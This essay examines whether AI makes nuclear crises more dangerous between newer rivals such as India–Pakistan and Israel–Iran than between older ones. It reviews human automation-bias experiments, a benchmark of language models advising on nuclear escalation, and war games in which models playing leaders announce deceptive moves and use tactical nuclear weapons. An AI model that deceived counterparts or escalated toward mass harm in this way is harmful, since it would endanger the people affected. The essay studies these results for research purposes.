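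There is better evidence that precise intelligence affected when the attackers struck. Israeli officials say that attacking Khamenei's inner circle was an option even before the June war. They set it aside because Israel and the United States had agreed to put the nuclear programme first. In February 2026 Israel learned that a meeting planned for the evening of the 28th had moved to the morning, and the attackers changed their timing to match. A chance to kill a country's leaders in one room may last only hours, so two nuclear-armed states that could track each other's leaders this closely would have a new reason to strike first.

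As far as is publicly known, better targeting did not solve the original problem. People can be tracked through their phones and launchers can be spotted on roads, but a canister of uranium in a tunnel is harder to find. The attackers wrecked the plants they could find, but their attacks also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. The IAEA no longer knows where it is, though Israeli or American intelligence may.

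### Reassurance through Moscow

In late December 2025, Israel told Iran through Russia that it would not attack unless Iran attacked first, and Iran replied with a similar promise, according to Reuters' *Amid tensions* (2026). Qasim's *Managing Tension with Iran, Israel Seeks to Avoid Miscalculation* explains that Israel reportedly feared Iran would misread its intentions and strike pre-emptively. People who worry about inadvertent escalation want rivals to exchange messages like this, and this one seems to have been understood.

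Khamenei did not believe Israel's promise. Jewish Insider's *Israel and Iran walk a fine line between restraint and miscalculation* (2026) quotes a post in which he accused Israel of deception for asking for a ceasefire and then sending word that it did not want to fight. Israel had another motive for keeping Iran quiet. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in January that Israel was planning a heavy campaign against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports. About two months after the exchange of promises, Israel and the United States attacked Iran.

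The Israeli government may have meant the promise in December and changed its mind, or it may have been buying time. Either way, Iran's leaders will probably trust the next reassurance less, because an attack followed this one. In the earlier hotline example, a checkable explanation from the rival made an alarm much less worrying only because attackers could seldom fake one.

Negotiations have also lost some of their value as a signal. In June 2025 Iranian officials apparently assumed that Israel would not attack while Iran was talking to the United States, and the next round of talks was due in Oman two days after the bombing began. In February 2026 the head of the IAEA attended indirect American–Iranian talks in Geneva on the 17th and the 26th, and the attack came on the 28th. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that December, "There is no trust." Iran may now treat an invitation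 to talks as a reason to disperse its forces, and Israel may take the dispersal as preparation for an attack.

Limited exchanges can still end quickly. The Russian newspaper Izvestia (2026) reports that in June 2026 Israel shelled the southern suburbs of Beirut, Iran fired missiles at Israel, and Israel hit a petrochemical plant in Iran. Trump had urged both sides to hold back. Gambrell, in *Iran and Israel halt strikes*, reports that they then stopped, even though the attacks had threatened to restart the wider war. Neither side needed a hotline or a shared theory of escalation to stop, though Iran had no nuclear weapons.

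### Did the attacks bring an Iranian bomb closer?

On one reading, the attacks gave Iran a stronger motive to build nuclear weapons and left it with material for about ten. Iran had not built a weapon and was bombed anyway, while nobody has bombed North Korea since its first nuclear test. The Philadelphia Inquirer's sources say that more militant subordinates often replaced the officials Israel killed. Khamenei had publicly forbidden nuclear weapons on religious grounds, and his death removed whatever restraint that ruling provided.

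On the opposite reading, the attacks delayed a bomb and may deter Iran from trying again. Iran lost leading scientists and its known operating enrichment plants. Israeli spies and hackers have thoroughly penetrated the country, and the discovery of a new effort to build a weapon would probably bring another attack. Good surveillance would help deter Iran, because rushing to build a bomb in secret only makes sense if the work can stay secret. In its proposals for the April 2026 truce, Iran offered to commit to not seeking nuclear weapons, though a government under bombardment has a strong reason to make such an offer.

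The historical record is mixed. After Israel destroyed its reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret and with more resources, but Syria did not rebuild after a similar strike in 2007. Both readings may also be right about different periods. The attacks could have made Iran want a bomb more than it did before June 2025 while leaving it less able to build one for several years. Whether they were worthwhile would then depend on how the attackers use the delay, and 18 months of bombing and broken talks have not yet produced a settlement.

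Inspecting the Isfahan tunnels would help show whether Iran is rushing to build a nuclear weapon. If inspectors found the uranium there, still sealed in its canisters, the evidence for a rush would be much weaker. Empty tunnels would be alarming but would not prove that Iran was making a weapon. Hürriyet Daily News reports that in November the agency asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back in.

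### Saudi Arabia and the pact with Pakistan

An Iranian bomb might create more than one new nuclear rivalry. In 2018 Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran developed a nuclear weapon, his country would follow as soon as possible. Saudi Arabia has no known weapons programme and would need years to build a bomb. A civilian nuclear programme with its own enrichment plant would shorten that time, but it would also put Saudi Arabia in the position that made Iran a target. Saudi Arabia could instead rely on American protection, seek better relations with Iran, or turn to a country that already has the bomb.

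On 17 September 2025 Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed a mutual defence agreement under which each treats aggression against the other as aggression against itself. Eight days earlier Israel had bombed Hamas leaders in Qatar, a close American partner, which gave Gulf governments a new reason to doubt that their ties with the United States would protect them. The joint statement on the pact does not mention nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister gave conflicting answers about whether the pact covers them. This uncertainty may be useful to both countries, since an enemy has to allow for the possibility that it does.

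The 2026 war was an early test of Pakistan's pact with Saudi Arabia. Iran attacked targets in Saudi Arabia, yet Pakistan's most visible role was to mediate between Iran and the United States. That suggests the pact doesn't commit Pakistan to fight Iran automatically. The war doesn't show what Pakistan would do if Iran had a nuclear weapon and threatened to use it.

A Pakistani nuclear guarantee to Saudi Arabia could take several forms. A verbal promise would be easy to make but hard to believe, because Pakistan built its arsenal to deter India and might not want to risk it for another country. Stationing weapons in Saudi Arabia would be more convincing, but it would also place Pakistani launchers within reach of Israeli surveillance and leave Pakistan with fewer weapons at home to survive an Indian attack. India, Iran and Israel would all be watching the same force, and a movement meant to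 reassure Saudi Arabia could alarm any of them.

### What an Israeli–Iranian nuclear balance would lack at first

If Iran built a bomb, its first few weapons would be easier to eliminate than Pakistan's 126 launchers. Iran would have little experience of hiding nuclear weapons from a rival that had already hunted its conventional missiles with great success. It could put a weapon in a deep tunnel, but Israel might try to block the entrances. It could also move the weapon by road, but guards, drivers and their phones might give it away. Israel has had decades to develop its forces, and analysts widely believe that its submarines can carry nuclear missiles. Iran would therefore feel much more pressure than Israel to use its weapons early.

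Iran would also have trouble protecting the people who give the orders. Israeli officials say Mojtaba Khamenei, the late leader's son and successor, is largely isolated for his own safety and makes decisions only occasionally. A leader who can't safely use a phone may learn of an attack too late to respond. If he had authorised officers in advance to launch, they could mistake a broken cable or a jammed network for the signal to fire.

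Those officers would also have to decide which messages to trust. Iran's commanders know that a false summons lured their predecessors to their deaths in June 2025. Distrusting electronic messages would protect them from a similar trick, but in a nuclear crisis it could also lead them to ignore a genuine order to stand down.

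## What do experiments with people and language models show?

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from other factors, which records of a real crisis can't do. The researcher decides who gets AI advice and keeps the rest of the situation the same. Experiments are less realistic, though, because nobody in these studies faced a real incoming missile.

### People checking a machine's advice

In the largest of these studies, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide, within seven or ten seconds, whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. Participants then saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in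 training.

Respondents changed their answer after 23 percent of recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with a little, and 16 percent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that slight knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that deeper knowledge corrects this. But switching was not necessarily a mistake. On average, respondents identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than tossing a coin, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The switching rates are therefore only indirect evidence of who relies on AI too much.

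In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

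The cadets also responded to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched after 8.5 percent of recommendations from a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent from one still in training, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. This suggests that surveys of the public exaggerate how easily software would mislead officers. But training may not fully explain the difference, because the cadets were much better at recognising aircraft and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background and still found a gap, but their cadets were about 22 years old and came from one army.

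Both groups more often erred by ignoring good advice. Cadets and civilians each kept a wrong answer despite correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, although some may have been confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues note that the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the same kind of error when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that reading under stress. In a nuclear crisis, an officer who dismissed a correct "no attack" reading could do as much harm as one who believed a false alarm.

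The nine countries in the large survey were the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. The survey did not include India, Pakistan, Israel or Iran, so it can't show whether people in newer nuclear rivalries trust software more or less than others do. The crisis games that Wheeler and colleagues ran in Bahrain included Indian and Pakistani players but had no comparison group, so they can't isolate the effect of AI.

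### Do automated threats work better?

AI could also change what a nuclear threat achieves. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car, because the other driver then knows that no one else can swerve. A leader who lets a computer launch nuclear weapons might gain the same advantage. The Soviet Union built a partial version of such a system, called Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

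In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea on a sample of British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. Some read a vague threat, some an explicit nuclear threat that humans would carry out, and some an explicit nuclear threat with automated launch. The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons and whether Britain should back down.

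Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones and made respondents more willing to give in. There is weaker evidence that automation adds to these effects. All three samples provided some support, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the results "somewhat inconsistent". Their later article for War on the Rocks, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), omits this qualification and says that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. The earlier wording describes the strength of the evidence more accurately.

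Members of the public thought an automated system was more likely to cause a nuclear accident, but the members of parliament did not. That is worrying if it holds more widely, because politicians would have to approve or forbid such systems.

The result is hard to apply to South Asia. Pakistan keeps its red lines vague on purpose, and the experiment suggests that explicit threats frighten people more. But in the scenario, Russia is an invader trying to stop distant countries from helping its victim. Pakistan wants to deter an invasion of its own territory, and even a vague threat is easier to believe when a country's survival is at stake. Britain and Russia have also been nuclear rivals since the 1950s, much longer than India and Pakistan. And Pakistan could hardly automate a launch while it stores its warheads apart from its missiles.

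### Language models as advisers to real countries

Researchers can run language models through a simulated crisis thousands of times. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted with the details of the scenario. They also took little account of differences between opponents. Newer models seem better at accounting for those differences, but their answers still shift with the details of the scenario.

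*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. Researchers at CSIS, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios for it, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model acts as an adviser and picks one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

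The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Almost all of these were threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended it more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it also had the highest share of answers recommending no escalation, at 58 percent.

Jensen and colleagues varied which of the nine nuclear-armed states made the decisions and kept the scenarios otherwise identical. The table lists the states roughly from oldest nuclear power to newest.

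| State the model advises | Nuclear threat or use, all models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.6% | 5.5–12.6% |
| Russia | 16.9% | 10.8–28.1% |
| United Kingdom | 13.8% | 8.5–22.4% |
| France | 16.8% | 9.0–26.6% |
| China | 12.3% | 6.4–19.6% |
| Israel | 11.2% | 7.1–18.0% |
| India | 11.2% | 6.0–16.3% |
| Pakistan | 19.9% | 8.9–34.6% |
| North Korea | 31.1% | 13.8–55.0% |

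How long a country has had nuclear weapons doesn't explain the rates well, although two of the newest nuclear powers have the two highest. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998, but Pakistan's rate is nearly twice India's. Their average is 15.6 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for the United States and Russia.

Published doctrine is a better explanation. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while India and China have promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In a smaller sample that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned that promise. A model that gives Pakistan nuclear advice more often may be repeating what analysts have written about Pakistan. If so, its recommendations to a Pakistani officer would reflect how outsiders see Pakistan.

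Other scenarios deal with preventing or acquiring a bomb, which is closer to the position of Israel and Iran. When the models advised Israel on another country's nuclear programme, 22 percent of answers chose the most forceful intervention. The next highest figure among the sixteen countries in the paper's table was 9 percent, for France and the United States. The result for Israel matches its record of bombing reactors, which the models may have learned from. The 22 percent figure may be wrong, because one worked example in the paper labels taking no action "high intervention", and the same mistake may affect the scoring. When the models advised Iran on whether to build a bomb, about 95 percent of answers were against it.

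Asking the same question again often changed the advice. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and for 24 percent of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike, the rate of nuclear recommendations rose from 15.8 to 24.0 percent for DeepSeek, from 12.8 to 17.0 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 20.9 to 25.0 percent for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

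The language of the prompt may also matter. All the prompts were in English, but Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese. Indian, Pakistani, Israeli or Iranian officers might well write prompts in Hindi, Urdu, Hebrew or Persian.

### Language models as rival leaders

Experiments that ask a single question leave out the opponent's reply. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play each other in 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they would do and then chose their real move. The announcement could be a lie, and the opponent saw it only after both had moved. Nuclear moves also carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made them more extreme,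 and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

Each model filled 14 of the 42 seats, including both sides of a game against a copy of itself. The counts below are calculated from Payne's percentages.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1, by choice |
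| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six seats and lost all four games against other models. With one, it used them in all eight seats and won six. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios. If the finding holds, it is relevant to South Asia, where leaders would have very little time to respond to a missile warning.

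The rules of the game explain much of this escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side escalated further, and a big enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession fell behind, and a model that used a tactical nuclear weapon could win without having to govern a ruined country afterwards, as a real leader might have to.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its results give a rough check on how much the set-up matters. As an adviser in the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 0.01 percent of its answers. At that rate, its chance of using a nuclear weapon at least once in a 20-turn game would have been under 0.2 percent. In Payne's games, it used one in 9 seats out of 14. The same model can look almost harmless or very dangerous depending on its role and the rules, so neither figure is a good estimate of what it would do inside a military staff.

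Payne's games also give some reason to doubt that experience always makes rivals safer. The models kept a record of each other's behaviour and used it to predict the next move. In one game, GPT-5.2 had built a record over 18 turns of doing less than it announced. Gemini cited that record when it predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. The long history of restraint had made Gemini's prediction worse. Long-standing human rivals could make the same mistake, although they would normally have more information than a list of past moves.

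### What carries over to a real crisis

Payne's results have little bearing on targeting systems like Maven. A model that plays a president chooses its country's goals and how much risk to accept, while software that ranks targets is given its goal and fails in other ways, such as by relying on an outdated map. The results are more relevant to military staff who ask a chatbot how an enemy will react or have it play the enemy in a planning exercise.

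The benchmark comes closer to decision support because it asks for a recommendation. Its most useful result for an army may be the instability of the models' answers, since an officer who asks once cannot know that the next answer would be different. The Indian Army plans to introduce its own large language model and could run this test on it. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the base models they tested. Developers also replace models quickly, so the percentages for particular models will soon be mainly of historical interest.

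The human studies have the opposite problem, because they test real people on a task that takes seconds and has little to do with nuclear weapons. Commanders work in teams, can ask for more evidence and are held responsible for the result. They also follow orders, which can do harm even if nobody is biased, and an experiment on individuals can't detect that. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures required personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justified, the fault would lie with the organisation.

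### How to test the claim about newer rivals

None of these AI studies varies how long two rivals have had nuclear weapons, whether they have a hotline, or how safe their weapons are from a first strike. The aircraft task involves no nuclear rivalry. The British experiment keeps the same countries throughout and changes only the threat. Payne's two states, modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, each keep the same arsenal in every game, and one side's is always better protected. The benchmark changes which country the model advises, but those countries differ in doctrine, size and reputation as well as in how long they have had nuclear weapons. Its options also leave out private messages and requests for more information, so no model could use a hotline.

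A war game about hacking comes closest to varying how vulnerable the weapons are. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the game, in which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had officers, officials and academics from around the world play out a crisis. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The game did not test AI, but it supports the fear that people will exploit weaknesses they find in a rival's nuclear force.

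A better experiment would recruit officers and officials from India and Pakistan, and a second group from the United States and other older nuclear powers. Both groups would play fictional countries, so that doctrine and geography stayed the same. In every game, a warning report would suggest that the other side was preparing to launch. Some teams would get an AI system's assessment of the report and others only the raw report. The organisers would also decide at random which teams had a working hotline and which had a force that could survive a first strike. Horowitz expects confidence in that force to matter most, so if the budget allows only one of these two conditions, it should be the survivable force.

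The age of a rivalry is harder to simulate, because telling players that theirs is four years old would only test how they react to a number. Organisers could instead have some pairs play several practice crises against each other before the real test, while other pairs meet as strangers. Comparing the two groups would show whether experience with an opponent changes how AI affects a crisis.

The important result would be the difference between two effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teams escalated at these rates.

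| | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hotline | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| No hotline | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

AI would then make both situations more dangerous, and the lack of a hotline would add 10 points to AI's effect. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 475 teams in each of the four cells, or 1,900 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that 10-point difference. A 12-minute survey of 236 cadets was much easier to run. Having each team play repeatedly would reduce the number needed, but the full design would still be expensive.

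Researchers could start with language models, which are cheap to test. They could take the benchmark's escalation scenarios, add a sentence to tell the models that the two countries have a working hotline or that their missile submarines are safe, and give the models an option to call the other side before acting. The results would apply only to the models, but they could help researchers decide which conditions to test on officers.

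## Is AI more dangerous between new rivals than between old ones?

AI could make India and Pakistan more dangerous to each other and still do as much harm, or more, between the United States and Russia. A fair comparison needs four figures: the yearly risk of nuclear use in a newer rivalry with AI and without it, and the same two figures for an older rivalry. The comparative claim is that

(newer with AI − newer without AI) − (older with AI − older without AI)

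is greater than zero. Subtracting the older pair's rise removes any effect that AI has on all rivalries alike. Nobody knows any of the four figures, but invented ones show how much depends on the way we compare them.

| | Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk with AI | Rise in points | Ratio | Extra risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer pair | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.9 points |
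| Older pair | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.8 points |

AI raises the newer pair's risk of war by 0.5 percentage points and the older pair's by 0.2, so by this measure it is more dangerous for the newer pair, by 0.3 points. Relative to each pair's starting risk, AI is more dangerous for the older pair, because it doubles that pair's risk and raises the newer pair's by only half. A diplomat who wants to prevent as many wars as possible should use percentage points. A researcher who wants to know whether long experience protects rivals from AI should also look at the relative increase, because the newer pair's higher starting risk can make its increase in points larger.

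The danger also depends on how many people a war would kill. India and Pakistan have fewer than 200 warheads each, while the United States and Russia have thousands. If a US-Russian war killed ten times as many people as an Indian-Pakistani one, the smaller rise in its risk would still add four times as many expected deaths.

The amount of AI also differs between pairs. Suppose each AI system used for warning or targeting adds 0.05 points of risk for the newer pair and 0.02 for the older one. With ten systems each, risk rises by 0.5 and 0.2 points, as in the table. If the older pair has thirty systems, its risk rises by 0.6 points, more than the newer pair's, even though each system adds less risk. Analysts who say that newer rivals are more sensitive to AI and analysts who say that the older powers face more danger from it today can therefore both be right.

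### Three stages of trust

Horowitz offers the best-developed theory of who will use AI dangerously. He compares how well people think a technology works with how well it really works, and divides its life into three stages.

In the automation bias period, people expect too much of the technology. American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 because they overestimated the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Horowitz thinks AI threatens strategic stability most at this stage. A military might trust a warning algorithm that isn't ready, or take risks in a crisis because it believes AI lets it see everything the enemy does.

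Disappointments and accidents then create a trust gap, in which the technology works better than people believe. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles over repeating rifles that were already mature. A trust gap in nuclear warning could lead officers to ignore software that would have exposed a false alarm in time. Horowitz adds that a small gap might be useful, since a little doubt protects against automation bias.

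In the last stage, calibration, experience has brought expectations into line with performance. Horowitz offers this sequence as a conceptual model and acknowledges that some technologies, such as DVD players, were never hyped. An accident can also set adoption back.

The relevant experience in this model is with AI, and a country doesn't gain it by owning nuclear weapons for a long time. The United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945, but its analysts have had chatbots for only a few years. The chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026 looks like a typical mistake of the first stage. Countries that adopt AI later may start with more reliable software, but their officers may still have to learn its faults for themselves. Good training in AI should help in both new and old rivalries.

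### Who is tempted to automate?

A government's confidence in its second-strike capability is the other main part of Horowitz's theory. Suppose a government sees a 1 percent chance of a disarming attack each year and expects such an attack to succeed half the time. If automating its warning and launch systems would cut that success rate to one in ten, the yearly chance of losing its arsenal would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. Automation would also add a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an accidental launch, but a government that considers the two disasters equally bad would still automate.

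Automation does less for a government with a secure force. If it would only cut the attacker's chance of success from 2 percent to 1 percent, it reduces the yearly chance of losing the arsenal by 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the accident risk it adds. This government would therefore see the software as reckless, even though a government with a less secure force would see it as prudent.

Horowitz suggests that states that feel highly vulnerable, "such as North Korea or even Pakistan", might be more tempted by automation. This supports the claim that AI is more dangerous between new rivals to the extent that newer nuclear states also tend to have small, exposed arsenals. But his argument depends on vulnerability rather than on how recently a state acquired nuclear weapons, and his other main example is Russia, one of the two oldest nuclear powers. He thinks Russia's perceived conventional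 weakness relative to the United States could explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon underwater vehicle that Vladimir Putin described in 2018.

Other established nuclear powers have similar fears. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for SIPRI, describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report which warned that American technology for tracking mobile launchers had made China and Russia more concerned about their ability to retaliate. Even in the United States, a 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued that AI and better sensors threatened the survival of American missile submarines, and suggested exploring truck-mounted missiles as a supplement.

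Horowitz also thinks the type of government matters. An autocrat who distrusts his soldiers may prefer a system in which fewer people can refuse an order to launch. That motive could apply in Russia and China as well as in North Korea.

Bracken gives another reason to worry about newer nuclear states. He writes that people recognise the "classic" dangers of the Cold War, but that those of the present nuclear age "will have to be discovered along the way". He notes that advanced technology is spreading to countries that historically had little access to it. A newer nuclear state may therefore have to learn at the same time how its opponent behaves and how its own software fails.

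But Bracken argues that everyone, including the superpowers, is only starting to learn how to manage AI. American and Soviet officers learned to manage bombers and ballistic missiles, but that experience did not teach them how to tell whether a drone crossed a border on an officer's orders or because of a software fault. Some of their habits should still help, such as checking one sensor against another before believing an alarm. The argument from experience is strong only if many of the old lessons carry over to AI, and Bracken gives reasons to doubt that they do.

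### The older powers have more AI near their weapons

Saalman's survey of China, India and the United States is the best public comparison of nuclear powers' use of AI. She concludes that China and the United States have made significant progress in putting AI into nuclear and nuclear-related equipment, while India's AI weapons are "not strongly nuclear-related".

| Country | AI in or near nuclear forces, according to Saalman | Official information |
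|---|---|---|
| United States | Maintenance and mission planning for B-52H bombers; research on warhead design and upkeep | Extensive |
| China | Guidance for DF-26 missiles; early-warning systems; decision aids for bombers | Much less than the United States |
| India | Production of Agni and Prithvi missiles; an AI accelerator in Rafale fighters | Very little on nuclear uses |

The table partly reflects how open countries are about AI's links to their nuclear forces. In July 2022, India's defence ministry published a report on a wide range of military AI that did not contain the word "nuclear", and Saalman says Indian envoys to the United Nations have refused to discuss the connection. India could have more AI near its nuclear forces than it admits. Saalman also leaves out Russia and Pakistan, so her survey can't be used to compare the American–Russian rivalry with the Indian–Pakistani one.

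Many of the American examples pose little risk of a mistaken launch. Software that helps mechanics inspect a bomber may fail and ground the aircraft, but it doesn't produce warnings of an attack. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the Trident submarine missile and notes that the land-based Minuteman III doesn't use software that learns. The risk depends more on how much AI shapes the reports that reach leaders.

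American sources give different impressions of how much priority the Pentagon gives to nuclear uses of AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that these uses are "taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and ordinary operations, although work continues on protecting nuclear command from hackers. But according to Salem's *STRATCOM*, the head of US Strategic Command said at a symposium in August 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command while integrating AI and autonomous systems. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches.

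The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) counts intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support as parts of the "nuclear enterprise" that AI is already entering. Under this broader definition, the AI that Scharre and Depp consider the Pentagon's main focus could also affect nuclear decisions. For example, if AI helps mislead an analyst about a conventional troop movement, the analyst's report can alarm the officials who advise on nuclear alerts.

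The United States probably has more AI in that wider system than India or Pakistan, given how heavily American forces used it against Iran. The size of the gap is uncertain, and the Indian Army also used AI heavily in May 2025. The older powers' lead is a good reason to doubt that AI currently adds more danger between newer rivals, but it doesn't show that newer rivals would be safer than older ones if both used the same amount.

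### Does slow adoption protect poorer rivals?

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the speed of AI progress matters less than how fast militaries can absorb it. A military has to work a new tool into its training, doctrine and daily routines, which takes years. Horowitz directs Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, so the paper does not independently support his argument.

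Newer rivals could benefit from adopting AI slowly. Pakistan has fewer resources than India, and India's networks merged data slowly in 2025. If both militaries take ten years to adopt systems that the United States adopts in three, other countries may find many of the faults first.

The protection is weaker if only one side is slow. If India learned to track Pakistan's launchers with AI long before Pakistan learned to hide them, Pakistan would be worse off than if neither had adopted AI. Pakistani planners could also react to Indian claims about AI well before the systems worked. And a state can buy equipment from abroad faster than it can train people to use it. India flies Israeli drones and Pakistan gets military data from China, so either could acquire advanced AI while its officers were still in Horowitz's first stage.

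Bracken adds that no technological advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or develop something better. If he is right, slow adoption will delay the danger without preventing it.

### Old rivals misread each other too

The argument about missing signalling norms holds only if older rivals understand each other better than newer ones do. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, doubts that Russia and the West share even the basic idea of deterrence. Deterrence in English centres on threatening a response so that an enemy won't attack. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, means restraining or holding back, and includes acting early to limit what an opponent can do.

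Russia, like Pakistan, is vague on purpose. Its 2024 nuclear policy stresses keeping an adversary uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation. Western analysts have filled in some of the missing detail with their own assumptions. One common assumption was that Russia kept low-yield nuclear weapons to exploit a gap in the American arsenal, but Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, two specialists whom Zatsepina cites, found no such reasoning in Russian military doctrine.

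Zatsepina argues that AI will amplify these misunderstandings. If engineers trained an American system on Western studies of Russia, it could repeat their mistakes while appearing objective. A Russian system could misread American signals in the same way. In 2021, experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre recommended "definitely using AI as a tool" to support decisions about strategic nuclear forces, with officials making the final choice. Zatsepina makes no claim about what Russia has installed and cites no case in which AI caused a misreading.

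Her analysis is a good objection to the idea that time alone produces understanding, since the two countries have been nuclear rivals for 77 years. But rivals can agree on what to do without agreeing on what deterrence means. American and Soviet captains could follow the 1972 rules for warships at sea whatever their governments thought of each other's doctrine. The older pair's advantage lies in practices like these, and it has shrunk. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

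### Distance, territory and unequal power

South Asia differs from the American–Russian rivalry in ways that have little to do with age. *Artificial Intelligence, Missile Systems, and Missile Defense* (Fortunato, 2026) treats AI as an addition to missile forces that were already dangerous. Fortunato points to short warning times, lasting hostility, unequal power, and cruise missiles that might carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Most of these problems are older than AI. In 1959, the American strategist Bernard Brodie identified the loss of decision time as the defining feature of missile warfare. Fortunato's article is a review, so it can't show how much each condition matters, but comparing pairs of rivals can help.

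| Pair | Years since both had tested weapons | Distance between capitals | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 28 | 700 km | India |
| India–China | 28 | 3,800 km | China |
| United States–North Korea | 20 | 11,000 km | United States |
| United States–Russia | 77 | 7,800 km | United States in conventional forces; nuclear forces roughly equal |

India's rivalries with Pakistan and China are the same age if we count from India's 1998 tests. (India also exploded a single device in 1974.) Both involve disputed borders. Yet China and India have fought less than India and Pakistan and made far fewer nuclear threats, despite the deadly border clash of 2020, and age can't explain that difference. Distance might explain it, though some Chinese missiles are much closer to Delhi than Beijing is. Doctrine might also explain it, since China and India have both promised not to use nuclear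 weapons first. Another reason may be the militant attacks that set off most crises between India and Pakistan.

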